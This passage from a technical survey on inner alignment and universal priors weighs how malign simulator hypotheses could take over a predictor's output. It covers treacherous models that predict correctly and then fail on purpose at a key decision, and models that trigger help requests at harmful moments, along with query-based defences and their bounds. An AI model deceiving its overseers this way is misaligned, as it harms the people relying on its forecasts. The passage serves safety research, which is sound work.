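In another exchange with Christiano, about the universal prior itself, Cohen put rough numbers on the comparison.

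| What the malign hypothesis must specify | Cohen's estimate in bits |
|---|---|
| A universe in which intelligent agents emerge | 18 |
| Output that starts only after they emerge | 18 |
| Agents who guess correctly how to control the output | 40 |
| Agents who decide to imitate the data behind important decisions | 15 |
| Agents who eventually make a false prediction on purpose | 5 |
| Total | 96 |

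He compared the total with 30 bits for a direct search for important decisions, which needs no simulators. On these figures, the honest program is ahead by 66 bits. Christiano thought a program could replace the first three rows with a search through many universes for a conspicuous signal that a civilization had built to be found. He thought such a signal was extremely likely to be easier to specify than an important decision. Cohen accepted that this would save a significant number of bits but still doubted that the simulators would come out ahead.

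These are guesses about programs that nobody has written, and Cohen gave wide ranges for most of them. For example, he estimated 18 to 100 bits for the direct search, and at the top of that range the simulators would be ahead by 4 bits.

The ratio also depends on the hypothesis class, because $\epsilon$ is a total over many hypotheses while $\delta$ is the weight of one. Suppose the true hypothesis leaves the next ten bits to chance. A designer who allows only single-sequence programs must replace it with 1,024 programs, one for each possible outcome. Each has 1/1,024 of the original weight, so $\delta$ falls by a factor of 1,024. If the malign hypotheses keep the same total weight, the ratio rises by the same factor, even though the full mixture's predictions for those ten bits haven't changed.

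### When one hypothesis makes the prediction

This kind of splitting doesn't affect a full mixture, which adds the pieces back together, but it can affect a predictor that follows only its single best hypothesis. Christiano thinks real systems are likely to resemble the second kind. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, he compared training a neural network to searching for the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight, and he expected efficient algorithms to run one hypothesis most of the time. Kosoy thought such algorithms could probably consider several. She pointed out that a malign hypothesis is itself an efficient algorithm and has to keep track of at least two possibilities, its own universe and the one it is attacking.

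As another example, suppose the plain explanation takes 800 bits and a simulation takes 805, so the plain one has 32 times the weight. Both fit all the data so far. The next ten bits will determine an important decision. The plain explanation models them as fair coin flips, while the simulation predicts one particular string that would benefit the simulators.

| Predictor | Leading hypothesis | Probability of the simulators' string |
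|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | – | 3.1% |
| Single best stochastic hypothesis | plain, 800 bits | 0.1% |
| Single best single-sequence program | simulation, 805 bits | 100% |

In the last row, each version of the plain explanation has to include the ten bits, so it is 810 bits long. The simulation is shorter than any one of them, so it determines the whole prediction with only 3% of the total weight. It comes first because it fixes an outcome that the plain explanation leaves to chance. (The example assumes that every outcome takes ten extra bits to specify. A version that prints ten zeros might need fewer and come first instead, but its prediction would be arbitrary.) A random-input program avoids the problem if the predictor keeps the program's code separate from the unread part of the tape.

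Splitting can also reduce the simulators' influence, as Wyeth's hypotheses about the moment of intervention show. Suppose there are 1,024 possible moments, each with its own 810-bit program, and the plain explanation takes 805 bits. A predictor that chooses among the separate programs always follows the plain explanation, so the simulators have no influence.

If the designer merges the 1,024 programs into one stochastic hypothesis, it has the weight of an 800-bit program, more than any other hypothesis. But its probability is spread over 1,024 possible times for the intervention, so it gives an intervention at the first moment a probability of only 1/1,024. Each moment that passes without an intervention raises the probability of one at the next moment and lowers the hypothesis's weight. By the time the probability reaches 1/32, only 32 of the original programs still fit the observations,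 and the plain explanation has as much weight as the merged hypothesis. The merged hypothesis therefore never predicts an intervention with a probability above about 3% while it has the most weight.

Neither deterministic nor stochastic hypotheses are safer in general for a predictor that picks one hypothesis. Splitting harms whichever explanation leaves more undecided, and that could be either the plain one or the malign one.

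Malign hypotheses also make the worst case for single-best prediction more realistic. Poland and Hutter showed that a single-best predictor can make one mistake for every rival that starts with at least as much weight as the truth. Cohen finds this implausible for ordinary rivals. If the first observation were a paragraph of text, he would expect at least half of the heavier rivals to get it wrong and drop out together. Rivals that remain after a long run of data are different because they can predict correctly and may be choosing when to stop doing so.

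Christiano noted that if a treacherous model is 100 bits shorter than the intended one, adding 100 meaningless bits to it gives about $2^{100}$ versions, none longer than the intended model. In a full mixture, dividing a hypothesis into padded copies doesn't increase its total weight. But if a predictor keeps only a short list of its best hypotheses, the copies could fill the whole list.

A commenter on Cohen's post described a case of this kind, in which ten billion models have equal weight and agree on everything so far, but only one is true. If the predictor keeps 10,000 of them and breaks ties arbitrarily, the chance that it keeps the true model is one in a million. If the true model is missing, every model on the list could make the same harmful prediction at the same step. To guarantee that the true model is on the list, the predictor would have to keep all ten billion.

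## Safety guarantees from asking for help when hypotheses disagree

A predictor that keeps many hypotheses can abstain when they disagree and ask a human for the answer, which is called a query. If one of the hypotheses is true and they all predict the same thing, the prediction is correct, even if most of the others are malign. A malign hypothesis can therefore cause unnecessary queries, but it can't determine the prediction. How useful this is depends on the number of queries, which depends heavily on whether the hypotheses are deterministic.

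### Learning without mistakes

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies learners that may answer "I don't know" a limited number of times but must be accurate whenever they give any other answer. For a finite list of deterministic hypotheses, the paper's simplest algorithm answers when all the surviving hypotheses agree and asks when they don't. Each query refutes at least one hypothesis, so a list of $k$ hypotheses leads to at most $k-1$ queries.

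In one example, a bar owner wants to predict fights. One patron starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a second patron, the peacemaker, is there too. With 10 patrons there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the owner needs at most 89 queries, although 1,024 different groups of patrons could turn up.

Avoiding every mistake can require many queries. With 10,000 equally weighted hypotheses, a learner that asks for help whenever they disagree may need 9,999 queries, while the majority vote described earlier makes at most 13 mistakes.

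### Kosoy's rule for deterministic hypotheses

In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy sketched a compromise between voting and full agreement. The predictor imitates a human who chooses between 0 and 1, and every hypothesis is deterministic. She makes four assumptions about safety:

- The designer knows $\delta$, the lower bound on the true hypothesis's weight. The predictor discards all lighter hypotheses at the start.
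- The designer also knows $\epsilon$, the upper bound on the total malign weight.
- A predictor that uses any part of the prior without malign hypotheses is safe.
- Replacing a safe prediction with a query is also safe.

At each step, let $p_0$ be the total prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, and $p_1$ the total for those that predict 1. The predictor outputs 0 if $p_0 > p_1 + \epsilon$ or if $p_1 = 0$. It outputs 1 if $p_1 > p_0 + \epsilon$ or if $p_0 = 0$. Otherwise, it asks the human and discards the hypotheses that were wrong.

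Suppose $p_0$ is 0.6 and $p_1$ is 0.3, with $\epsilon = 0.001$. Removing every malign hypothesis would lower $p_0$ by at most 0.001, so the output would still be 0. That output can still be wrong, because a majority of honest hypotheses can be wrong, and the rule relies on the third assumption to make such mistakes harmless. Kosoy found that assumption plausible but wanted a formal justification for it.

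The number of queries follows from how quickly they remove weight:

1. At a query, $p_0$ and $p_1$ differ by at most $\epsilon$. While the total weight is much larger than $\epsilon$, the answer therefore removes about half of it.
2. The total starts at no more than 1, so after about $\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ queries it is down to roughly $\epsilon$.
3. Each surviving hypothesis has a weight of at least $\delta$, so only about $\epsilon/\delta$ of them are left.
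4. Every further query still refutes at least one hypothesis, so there can be only about $\epsilon/\delta$ more.

The predictor needs about $\log_2(1/\epsilon) + \epsilon/\delta$ queries in total. If $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, each term is about 10, so the total is about 20. (Step 2 simplifies slightly, and a careful count gives at most 28.) If $\epsilon/\delta$ is $2^{100}$, which Christiano considers possible, the second term is about $10^{30}$. At one query per second, that many queries would take $4 \times 10^{22}$ years.

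### Whether a better rule could avoid the ratio

Christiano gave an example to show that no rule can do much better without further assumptions. There are $N$ hypotheses about the human, only one true, and $N$ decisions. For most decisions, a single bad hypothesis disagrees with all the others. For one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the bad hypotheses agree on a catastrophic prediction and only the true one disagrees. Since one hypothesis disagrees with the rest every time, the predictor has to ask every time, and most answers refute only one hypothesis.

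If the weights are equal, the number of queries grows as one over the weight of the true hypothesis. The same is true of Kosoy's rule, because in the example $\epsilon$ is nearly 1 and $\delta$ is $1/N$. Her rule needs fewer queries only when the malign hypotheses have little total weight.

A large ratio of malign weight to the truth's weight is harmful only if the malign weight is spread across many hypotheses. Cohen pointed out that one query is enough to stop a single malign hypothesis, even if it has a million times the weight of the truth. He also expected many malign hypotheses to make their false predictions at the same important moments, so that one answer would refute them together. Spreading out the false predictions would exhaust the human's patience, but the hypotheses that made them first would gain nothing.

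Christiano replied that if the human will answer only a billion queries and there are a billion competent malign hypotheses, the damage should be at least as bad as what an attack at the billionth-best opportunity would cause. Otherwise, one of the hypotheses could have done more harm by attacking at a better opportunity. He admitted that this argument isn't fully formal, and Cohen's expectation isn't a theorem either.

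Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that the ratio is small to begin with because, as Cohen argued earlier, specifying a direct search for important decisions should take fewer bits than describing simulators. They add that the simulators would have to go ahead despite the resources the scheme requires and despite having no way to check whether it worked.

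### A person who is slightly unpredictable

Kosoy's bound depends on determinism, because $\delta$ is the weight of one hypothesis that gets every choice right. She described determinism as a simplifying assumption that she expected to be able to remove.

Suppose a person faces 1,000 choices between a usual and an unusual option and picks the unusual one at random 1.3% of the time. Each choice then has about 0.1 bits of unpredictability, so the 1,000 choices have about 100 bits in total. There are roughly $2^{100}$ typical ways for the choices to turn out. The weights of all deterministic hypotheses add up to at most 1, so the one that matches what the person does will typically have a weight of about $2^{-100}$ or less.

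No fixed $\delta$ can accommodate this. If $\delta = 0.0001$, the predictor can keep at most 10,000 hypotheses. Even if the designer chose the 10,000 most probable sequences of choices, the chance that one of them matched all 1,000 choices would be only about one in 30,000. Queries would eventually refute every hypothesis. Kosoy's rule would then require the predictor to output both 0, because $p_1 = 0$, and 1, because $p_0 = 0$. The designer could make $\delta$ smaller to allow for more choices, but the bound on queries would double with every 10 additional choices.

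A stochastic hypothesis about a person and the code of a random-input program both keep the same prior weight however many choices there are. If the designer allows only programs that each output a single sequence, a bound that depends on the weight of one hypothesis can rise from about 20 queries to $10^{27}$.

### An imitator for random choices

The post under discussion presented a method that allows for such noise. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that learns from a human demonstrator while acting in a world that never resets. Its hypotheses are stochastic models of the demonstrator. No single choice need refute any of them, so the imitator ranks them by posterior weight. At each step it does the following:

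1. It goes down the ranking and keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all those above it.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these top models gives to the action, and takes the action with that probability.
3. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability it queries, and the demonstrator chooses the action.

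For example, suppose there are three models and two actions.

| Model | Posterior weight | Probability of action A | Probability of action B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If $\alpha$ is 0.05, the imitator keeps all three models. It takes action A with probability 0.2, takes action B with probability 0.3, and queries with probability 0.5. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, it drops model 3, and these probabilities become 0.6, 0.3, and 0.1. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the imitator keep more models and query more often.

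As long as the true model is among the top models, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the demonstrator would be. So if the demonstrator would never take some action, the imitator won't take it on its own either, no matter how many malign models assign it a high probability.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients. Each client cares about four features, such as vegetarian options or a Michelin star, and wants each one with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gives $3^{12}$ = 531,441 models of the agent. A client leaves if the recommendations favor the wrong probabilities by a likelihood ratio above 100. With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the imitator averaged about 487 queries per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, and no client left.

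### What the theorems guarantee

The main assumption is realizability, meaning that the demonstrator's true policy is one of the models. The set of models must be countable, but the environment can be anything. If the true model has prior weight $w$, it stays among the top models forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. For example, if $w = 0.0001$ and $\alpha = 0.000001$, this probability is at least 99%.

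The proof uses the fact that one divided by the true model's posterior weight never increases on average. By Ville's inequality, used earlier, the chance that this weight ever falls from $w$ to $\alpha$ is at most $\alpha/w$. While the weight is above $\alpha$, the true model must be among the top models.

The limit on queries is much weaker. Let $\theta_t$ be the probability of a query at step $t$, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of possible actions. Then

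$$\mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big] \le \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w} + 12\Big)$$

With two actions and the same $w$ and $\alpha$, the right-hand side is about $5 \times 10^{23}$, whereas Kosoy's rule needed about 20 queries for a true hypothesis of the same weight. Since $\alpha$ has to be smaller than $w$, the bound grows at least as fast as $1/w^4$. The actual number of queries may be far lower. If the 531,441 restaurant models start with equal weights, the bound is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, yet the imitator needed only hundreds of queries. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better bound is possible. They suggest starting with a long run of queries, which would quickly raise the weight of the true model if many models were wrong early on.

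The theorem limits the sum of the cubes of the query probabilities, so it allows infinitely many queries. If the probability of a query at step $t$ is $1/\sqrt{t}$, the cubes add up to about 2.6, but the expected number of queries is about 2,000 in the first million steps and 63,000 in the first billion. Cohen gave a similar warning about extending Kosoy's argument to stochastic hypotheses. Probabilities that shrink to zero can still have an infinite sum, which can't happen if every probability is 0 or 1.

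The sum of the query probabilities also affects safety. Suppose the demonstrator takes some harmful action 1% of the time, and the imitator queries the demonstrator 50% of the time. The imitator takes the action on its own at most 1% of the time, and the demonstrator takes it in response to a query another 0.5% of the time, so the action occurs at most 1.5% of the time. In general, a step can multiply the probability of an action by up to $1 + \theta_t$, and over many steps these factors multiply together.

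Two further theorems compare whole histories under the imitator and the demonstrator. They assume that the world and the demonstrator respond to an action the same way whoever chose it. The relative entropy between the two distributions over histories grows no faster than $t^{2/3}$, so the average per step goes to zero. An event that is sufficiently unlikely when the demonstrator acts throughout is also unlikely under the imitator.

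The bound for unlikely events is extremely loose. With the numbers above, it is vacuous even for a single step unless the demonstrator's probability for the event is below about $10^{-34{,}000{,}000}$. The simple argument about harmful actions gives a much stronger bound here, since one step can at most double the probability. These theorems establish that safe imitation of a noisy person is possible in principle, but they don't give usable numbers.

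### Why small errors are expensive to detect

One wrong prediction refutes a deterministic hypothesis, but a stochastic hypothesis with a slightly wrong probability loses weight very slowly, as with the 50.6% coin earlier. A model that gives an action a probability of 0.51 when the true probability is 0.5 loses about 0.0003 bits per answer relative to the true model, so it takes about 35,000 answers for the true model to make up a deficit of 10 bits.

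The imitator takes even longer. If its top models give action A probabilities of 0.5 and 0.51, it takes A with probability 0.5 and the other action with probability 0.49, so it queries on only 1% of steps. It would need about 3.5 million steps to collect 35,000 answers. If two models differ by a small amount $d$, each answer provides evidence proportional to $d^2$, and the imitator gets an answer with probability about $d$, so the evidence per step is proportional to $d^3$, which explains the cubes in the theorem.

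Christiano conjectured that Kosoy's bound would become roughly $(\epsilon/\delta)^2$ for stochastic humans, because malign hypotheses could act through small shifts in probability. The 10 in Kosoy's example would become 100, and $2^{100}$ would become $2^{200}$.

In their work on "knows what it knows" learning, Li and colleagues show that $\frac{1}{2a^2}\ln\frac{2}{f}$ queries are enough to estimate the bias of a single coin to within $a$, with a probability of failure of at most $f$. For an accuracy of 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, that is about 18,400 queries, whereas a learner that could observe the bias directly would need one. They left open whether there is a general way to adapt an algorithm for deterministic hypotheses to noisy answers.

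Diuk, Li and Leffler (2009), in *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning*, solved the case of $k$ forecasters, one of whom always gives the true probability of rain. The learner asks what the weather was whenever the remaining forecasters disagree by more than $a$, and keeps a running total of each one's squared errors. It drops a forecaster once another has done clearly better on the days when the two disagreed. This takes on the order of

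$$\frac{k}{a^2}\ln\frac{k}{f}$$

queries, and they prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor. For 10 forecasters and the same accuracy as before, the formula gives about 530,000, compared with at most 9 queries for 10 deterministic hypotheses.

Their bound grows only slightly faster than the number of hypotheses, so noise alone doesn't make it quadratic. If Christiano's conjecture is right, the extra factor probably comes from the accuracy that safety requires. A weather forecast can be wrong by 1% without much harm, but a malign hypothesis would make its 1% error on the decision where it matters most.

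### Refusing to act

A predictor could also respond to disagreement by blocking the action. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to consulting a committee of experts when one of them has the correct theory but nobody knows which one. A majority vote could miss a danger that only this expert sees. The committee can't underestimate the risk if it uses the highest estimate of harm that any member gives.

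The guardrail keeps a set of top theories the same way the imitator does. It rejects an action if any of these theories assigns that action too high a probability of harm. If $\alpha$ is less than $f$ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least $1 - f$ the guardrail never underestimates the true risk. This holds even if the data don't come from independent repetitions of the same process.

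Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated ten-armed gambling machine that explodes if a payout is too large. With a very small $\alpha$, the guardrail rejected nearly every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, explosions were frequent. Values in between worked about as well as averaging the theories' estimates.

They have no bound on this overcaution. A simple theory that predicts harm from a harmless action can survive indefinitely, because the guardrail blocks the action that would refute it. They suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. Querying the mentor takes more effort than refusing to act, but it can remove the theory that caused the problem.

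### Asking only about unfamiliar situations

All these methods require the designer to choose a prior over a set of hypotheses that includes the truth. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the prior with the assumption that if the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one. The mentor follows a fixed deterministic policy, and the agent tries to avoid catastrophe about as reliably as the mentor does.

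In the worst case, an agent that asks a mentor for help on a shrinking fraction of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, where the right action in one section gives no information about the right action in the next. The agent never gets help in most sections, so it has to guess there.

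The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough that the agent could learn it if mistakes were harmless. The agent follows its best guess about the policy, occasionally asks the mentor for help at random, and always asks when the situation is too far from any in which it has seen the mentor take the proposed action. If one number describes each situation, the agent's added risk of catastrophe over $T$ steps shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/3}$, and the number of queries grows roughly as $T^{5/6}$. For a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives a 1% added risk and 100,000 queries. If it takes ten numbers to describe a situation, the added risk is about 50% and the agent makes about 720,000 queries.

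An agent that also wants high rewards faces a harder problem. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with two unlabelled actions, one leading to heaven forever and the other to hell. The agent can't work out which is which by reasoning, and trying one may be fatal. The paper proves that, under the same similarity assumption, an agent with a mentor can approach the mentor's average reward while asking for help on a shrinking fraction of steps, even if there are infinitely many situations. The policies in this paper are also deterministic, so neither result covers a mentor who acts at random.

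### Whether asking is safe

Kosoy's fourth assumption was that a query can't make a safe prediction unsafe. She said that people should question it, and Demski does so in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021). A malign hypothesis can't control the output, but it can control when the system asks for help by disagreeing at that moment. It could make a self-driving car ask for help in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre. It could also disagree when the human is likely to answer badly, or when the question itself would have harmful consequences. Demski considers this objection close to fatal. Christiano had a related worry, that many well-behaved systems might all stop at once.

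A human has to remain available after the system has been trained somewhere safe, because nobody can calculate when it will make its last query, even if it makes few in total. Demski points out that two programs can agree for longer than any computable function of their length before they differ.

Demski also doubts that the truth can stay among the top hypotheses. No realistic hypothesis about a person is exactly right, so a malign one will sometimes predict better, and the best benign one may drop out of the top set. He estimates that even if his own behaviour were completely deterministic, the predictor might have to consider $10^{100}$ hypotheses to include an exact copy of his brain. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that realizability is often infeasible. They suggest that a good approximation to the demonstrator might be enough, but they leave the proof to others.

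*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* applies the method beyond imitation, to an agent that pursues rewards but is penalized for departing from a model of trusted behaviour. An ordinary Bayesian imitator is a poor model for this purpose because it gives some probability to actions the trusted person would never take. With the cautious imitator and a small enough $\alpha$, the penalty is at least as strict as one based on the person's own policy. But there may be no policy that stays close to such a cautious model, and the agent may need human oversight indefinitely.

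## Predictors that are part of the world or short of computing time

A predictor changes the world it predicts when it queries a human for help or when people read its forecasts. The equivalence between random-input programs and stochastic hypotheses doesn't guarantee that the true world is among an agent's hypotheses, or that the agent could finish its calculations in time. Both conditions can fail for a physical machine with limited computing power, and the form of its hypotheses can then matter again.

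### A world that contradicts its predictor

Suppose a device reads the predictor's forecast, the probability that the next bit is 1, before printing each bit. It prints a 1 if the forecast is below 1/2 and a 0 otherwise. If the forecast is 0.3, the device prints a 1, so the true probability of a 1 was 1. If the forecast is 0.5 or 0.8, it prints a 0, so the true probability was 0. Every forecast is wrong by at least 0.5, so each step adds at least 1/4 to the total squared error, and the total is infinite.

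This doesn't contradict Solomonoff's convergence theorem. The device needs the predictor's output to run, and the Solomonoff predictor is uncomputable, so the device is not in the hypothesis class. Realizability therefore fails, whether the class consists of random-input programs or stochastic hypotheses. Putnam's argument used the same construction, but here it describes an ordinary situation, such as investors who read a published forecast and do the opposite.

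In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen suggests that a Bayesian agent could restrict its model to the world outside its computer, conditional on the computer continuing to work. The agent then doesn't have to fit a model of itself inside itself. But this doesn't help if something outside the computer depends on the agent's forecasts.

Randomizing the forecast helps. Suppose the predictor flips a fair coin to choose between forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51, and the device prints a 1 after 0.49 and a 0 after 0.51. Before the coin lands, the probability of a 1 is 1/2, and both forecasts are within 0.01 of it. But anyone who sees the forecast can still work out the next bit with certainty, so the forecast is accurate only relative to what the predictor knew before the flip.

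### Oracles that answer some questions at random

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) turns this idea into a general tool. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program couldn't settle by calculation. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that machine $M$ prints 1 greater than $p$?", where $M$ may consult the same oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random, with any probability of answering yes.

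A machine might test whether its own probability of printing 1 is greater than 1/2, then print 0 if it is and 1 if it is not.

| Chance that the oracle answers yes | Chance that the machine prints 1 | Answer that the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | no |
| 70% | 30% | no |
| 50% | 50% | either |
| 0% | 100% | yes |

Only the third row is consistent. The probability that the oracle's random answer is yes depends on the threshold. If the machine queries the oracle with a threshold of 0.7 instead, the oracle must answer yes 30% of the time.

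A more familiar oracle, which reports whether any ordinary program halts, would let a machine predict ordinary programs but not other machines that use the same oracle.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists. For a finite list of questions, with a limit on how often each machine can consult the oracle, they give an elementary proof based on game theory:

1. Assign a player to each question, with a choice between yes and no.
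2. Pay the player $p$ for answering no. For answering yes, pay the probability that $M$ prints 1, given how all the players answer.
3. Add extra players to supply independent answers for machines that ask the same question more than once.
4. The game has a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. In equilibrium, a player answers yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below, and randomizes only if they are equal. These are the rules for the oracle.

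Conversely, if agents use a reflective oracle to choose their actions, they play a Nash equilibrium. Any randomness in their strategies comes from the oracle's random answers.

A random-input program would serve a predictor inside the world as well as a stochastic hypothesis would. Given the right probabilities, the program could use coin flips to produce the oracle's random answers, provided nobody can consult the flips in advance. If the oracle could read them before answering, the contrary machine's output would already be fixed, and neither answer about it would be consistent. Self-reference therefore rules out an agent that insists on a fully specified sequence, but not one that uses random-input programs.

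### A universal mixture that can predict itself

Two Bayesian players who try to predict each other face a similar difficulty. Each needs a hypothesis class that includes the other's strategy, but that strategy depends on the other's hypothesis class. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses a universal mixture over every environment that a machine with a reflective oracle can compute to solve this problem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

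Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, go further and make each hypothesis a whole universe that contains the agent. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Evidence about itself can then be evidence about others, for instance if it is playing against a copy of itself. Their construction has four main steps:

1. List all the machines that can flip coins and consult the reflective oracle, and give each machine $M$ a weight of $2^{-K(M)}$.
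2. To find a machine's probability for the next bit, ask the oracle whether it is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten questions narrow it down to an interval of width 1/1,024.
3. Average these probabilities by weight, and update the weights on each new bit.
4. Prove that some machine on the list can itself produce predictions at least as good as this average.

The fourth step is impossible for ordinary Solomonoff induction, because its mixture is harder to compute than any of the hypotheses in it. Here, the predictor's hypotheses can include a universe that contains it. The predictor's regret against the true universe is at most the length of the shortest description of a machine for that universe, and its predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one.

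Programs that stop printing cause a new problem, because the rules don't fully determine what probabilities the reflective oracle assigns to their next bit. For example, if a machine prints a 1 with probability 0.3, prints a 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever without printing, the oracle can assign a 1 any probability between 0.3 and 0.5. Meulemans and colleagues object that these arbitrary choices influence the mixture in a way unrelated to simplicity.

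They therefore define a second oracle, which answers questions only about the mixture's own predictions and leaves the missing probability unassigned. The drawback is that before printing each bit, a machine must set a limit on how many questions it will ask. Agents in such a universe can't plan perfectly, though they can get closer over time. The same prior may also be compatible with several oracles of this kind, and hence with several predictors.

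### Hypotheses that leave facts open

Kosoy's alternative, infra-Bayesianism, allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. The agent assigns no weights to these distributions and judges each action by its worst expected result across the set. Ordinary deterministic and stochastic hypotheses are special cases in which the set has only one member.

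For example, suppose every second bit is 0 and the contrary device prints the others. The hypothesis "every second bit is 0" includes every distribution in which this holds, and it is true however the device works. Suppose the agent can pay 40 cents to guess a bit and wins a dollar if it is right. On the predictable bits, it guesses 0 and gains 60 cents each time. On the others, a fixed guess could lose 40 cents every time. If the agent instead guesses by flipping a coin that the device can't see, it is right half the time whatever the device does, and gains an average of 10 cents per guess.

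Such guarantees can be weak. For example, the hypothesis "anything may happen" is true but useless for most decisions. The approach works well only if a hypothesis specifies the facts the agent needs.

In the physicalist form of the theory, which Kosoy developed with Appel, a hypothesis covers both the physical state of the universe and the results of computations. A general rule determines which computations the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a computation if a different result would have changed its physical history. For example, a pocket calculator runs the multiplication 7 × 8 because a different result would have changed its display. The agent locates itself wherever the universe runs the agent's program.

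This replaces the separate bridge rule in each hypothesis with one general rule, so simulators can't get a shorter rule by writing their output somewhere easy to describe. However, under this theory an agent can't prefer that the universe run fewer computations, so it can't regard any experience as worse than no experience.

Infra-Bayesian hypotheses may also suit predictors with limited computing power. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano worried that the simplest good algorithm for a real computer would focus on the parts of reality that matter for prediction, even though reality doesn't work that way. Kosoy answered that the result should be an infra-Bayesian hypothesis that models only what the available computing power can handle.

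### Equal probabilities at unequal cost

Random-input programs and stochastic hypotheses can require very different amounts of computing time. Suppose a program reads 100 coin flips, performs a complicated calculation on them and prints one bit. One run produces a sample, but finding the exact probability of a 1 may require running the program on all $2^{100}$ inputs, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion runs per second.

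Some programs have shortcuts for calculating the probability of an output, and sampling can help with the others. Ten thousand random runs usually estimate that probability to within 0.01. But a predictor needs probabilities given the data so far. If the program has already printed 100 unpredictable bits, only about one run in $2^{100}$ matches them, so sampling becomes as slow as trying every input.

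Converting in the other direction takes little computing time. If a stochastic hypothesis quickly gives the probability of the next bit, the earlier method of binary fractions quickly produces samples. A designer who limits running time therefore has to say which task must be fast. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* requires a hypothesis to be able to produce samples and to calculate the probability of any given string, both within the time limit.

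### Noise with a short program behind it

Pseudorandom generators show that the difference in computing time can be unavoidable. A pseudorandom generator is a fast deterministic program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string. No program that runs in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the seed length) can distinguish that string from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. Equivalently, no such program can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. The software library JAX, for example, produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, but modern cryptography depends on the closely related assumption that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

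Suppose a secure pseudorandom generator has 1,000 bits of code and stretches a 256-bit seed to a million bits. A predictor with unlimited time can try every seed and so describe the string in about 1,256 bits. A fast predictor needs about a million bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* proves more generally that, to a polynomial-time observer, the output of a secure generator contains almost as much randomness as true coin flips and almost no learnable structure.

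Feeding coin flips into the generator as a seed gives a fast random-input program. There can be no equally fast stochastic hypothesis with exactly the same probabilities:

1. The generator can produce at most $2^{256}$ of the $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible strings. Its distribution gives every other string probability zero.
2. A million true coin flips will therefore almost certainly have probability zero under this distribution, while anything the generator prints has a positive probability.
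3. A fast program that calculated these probabilities could tell the generator's output from coin flips, so the generator wouldn't be secure.

The equivalence theorem thus has no counterpart for hypotheses with a time limit. The two forms can still define the same distribution, but only one may be usable within that limit.

Even if Schmidhuber is right that a pseudorandom generator produces the apparent noise in our universe, a fast predictor that can't find the seed should treat the outcomes of quantum measurements as random. The best hypothesis it could use would be stochastic, even though the true one would be a program that outputs a single sequence.

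Limited computing time can turn pattern into noise, but it can also make the best hypothesis longer than the true one. In the Game of Life, an observer with unlimited time can apply the simple rule to every cell, but one with limited time does better to learn about the shapes that emerge, such as gliders, which move predictably across the grid. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* gives this as an example of how a learner can extract more structure than was in the program that generated the data.

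### Penalties and limits on running time

A speed prior penalizes a program's running time as well as its length. One version gives a program a weight of

$$\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that program $p$ takes to print $x$. A program of 100 bits that takes about a million steps then has a weight of $2^{-120}$. A program of 110 bits that takes 32 steps has a weight of $2^{-115}$, so it is ahead despite being longer.

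Schmidhuber introduced the first speed prior in 2002. It in effect counts a program's length twice, so the weight is roughly $2^{-2\ell(p)}/t(p,x)$. A program that copies coin flips from its tape gets longer with every flip, so a string of $n$ flips receives a probability of roughly $2^{-2n}$ instead of $2^{-n}$. The prior therefore doesn't dominate the fair-coin measure, so the usual proof of convergence fails.

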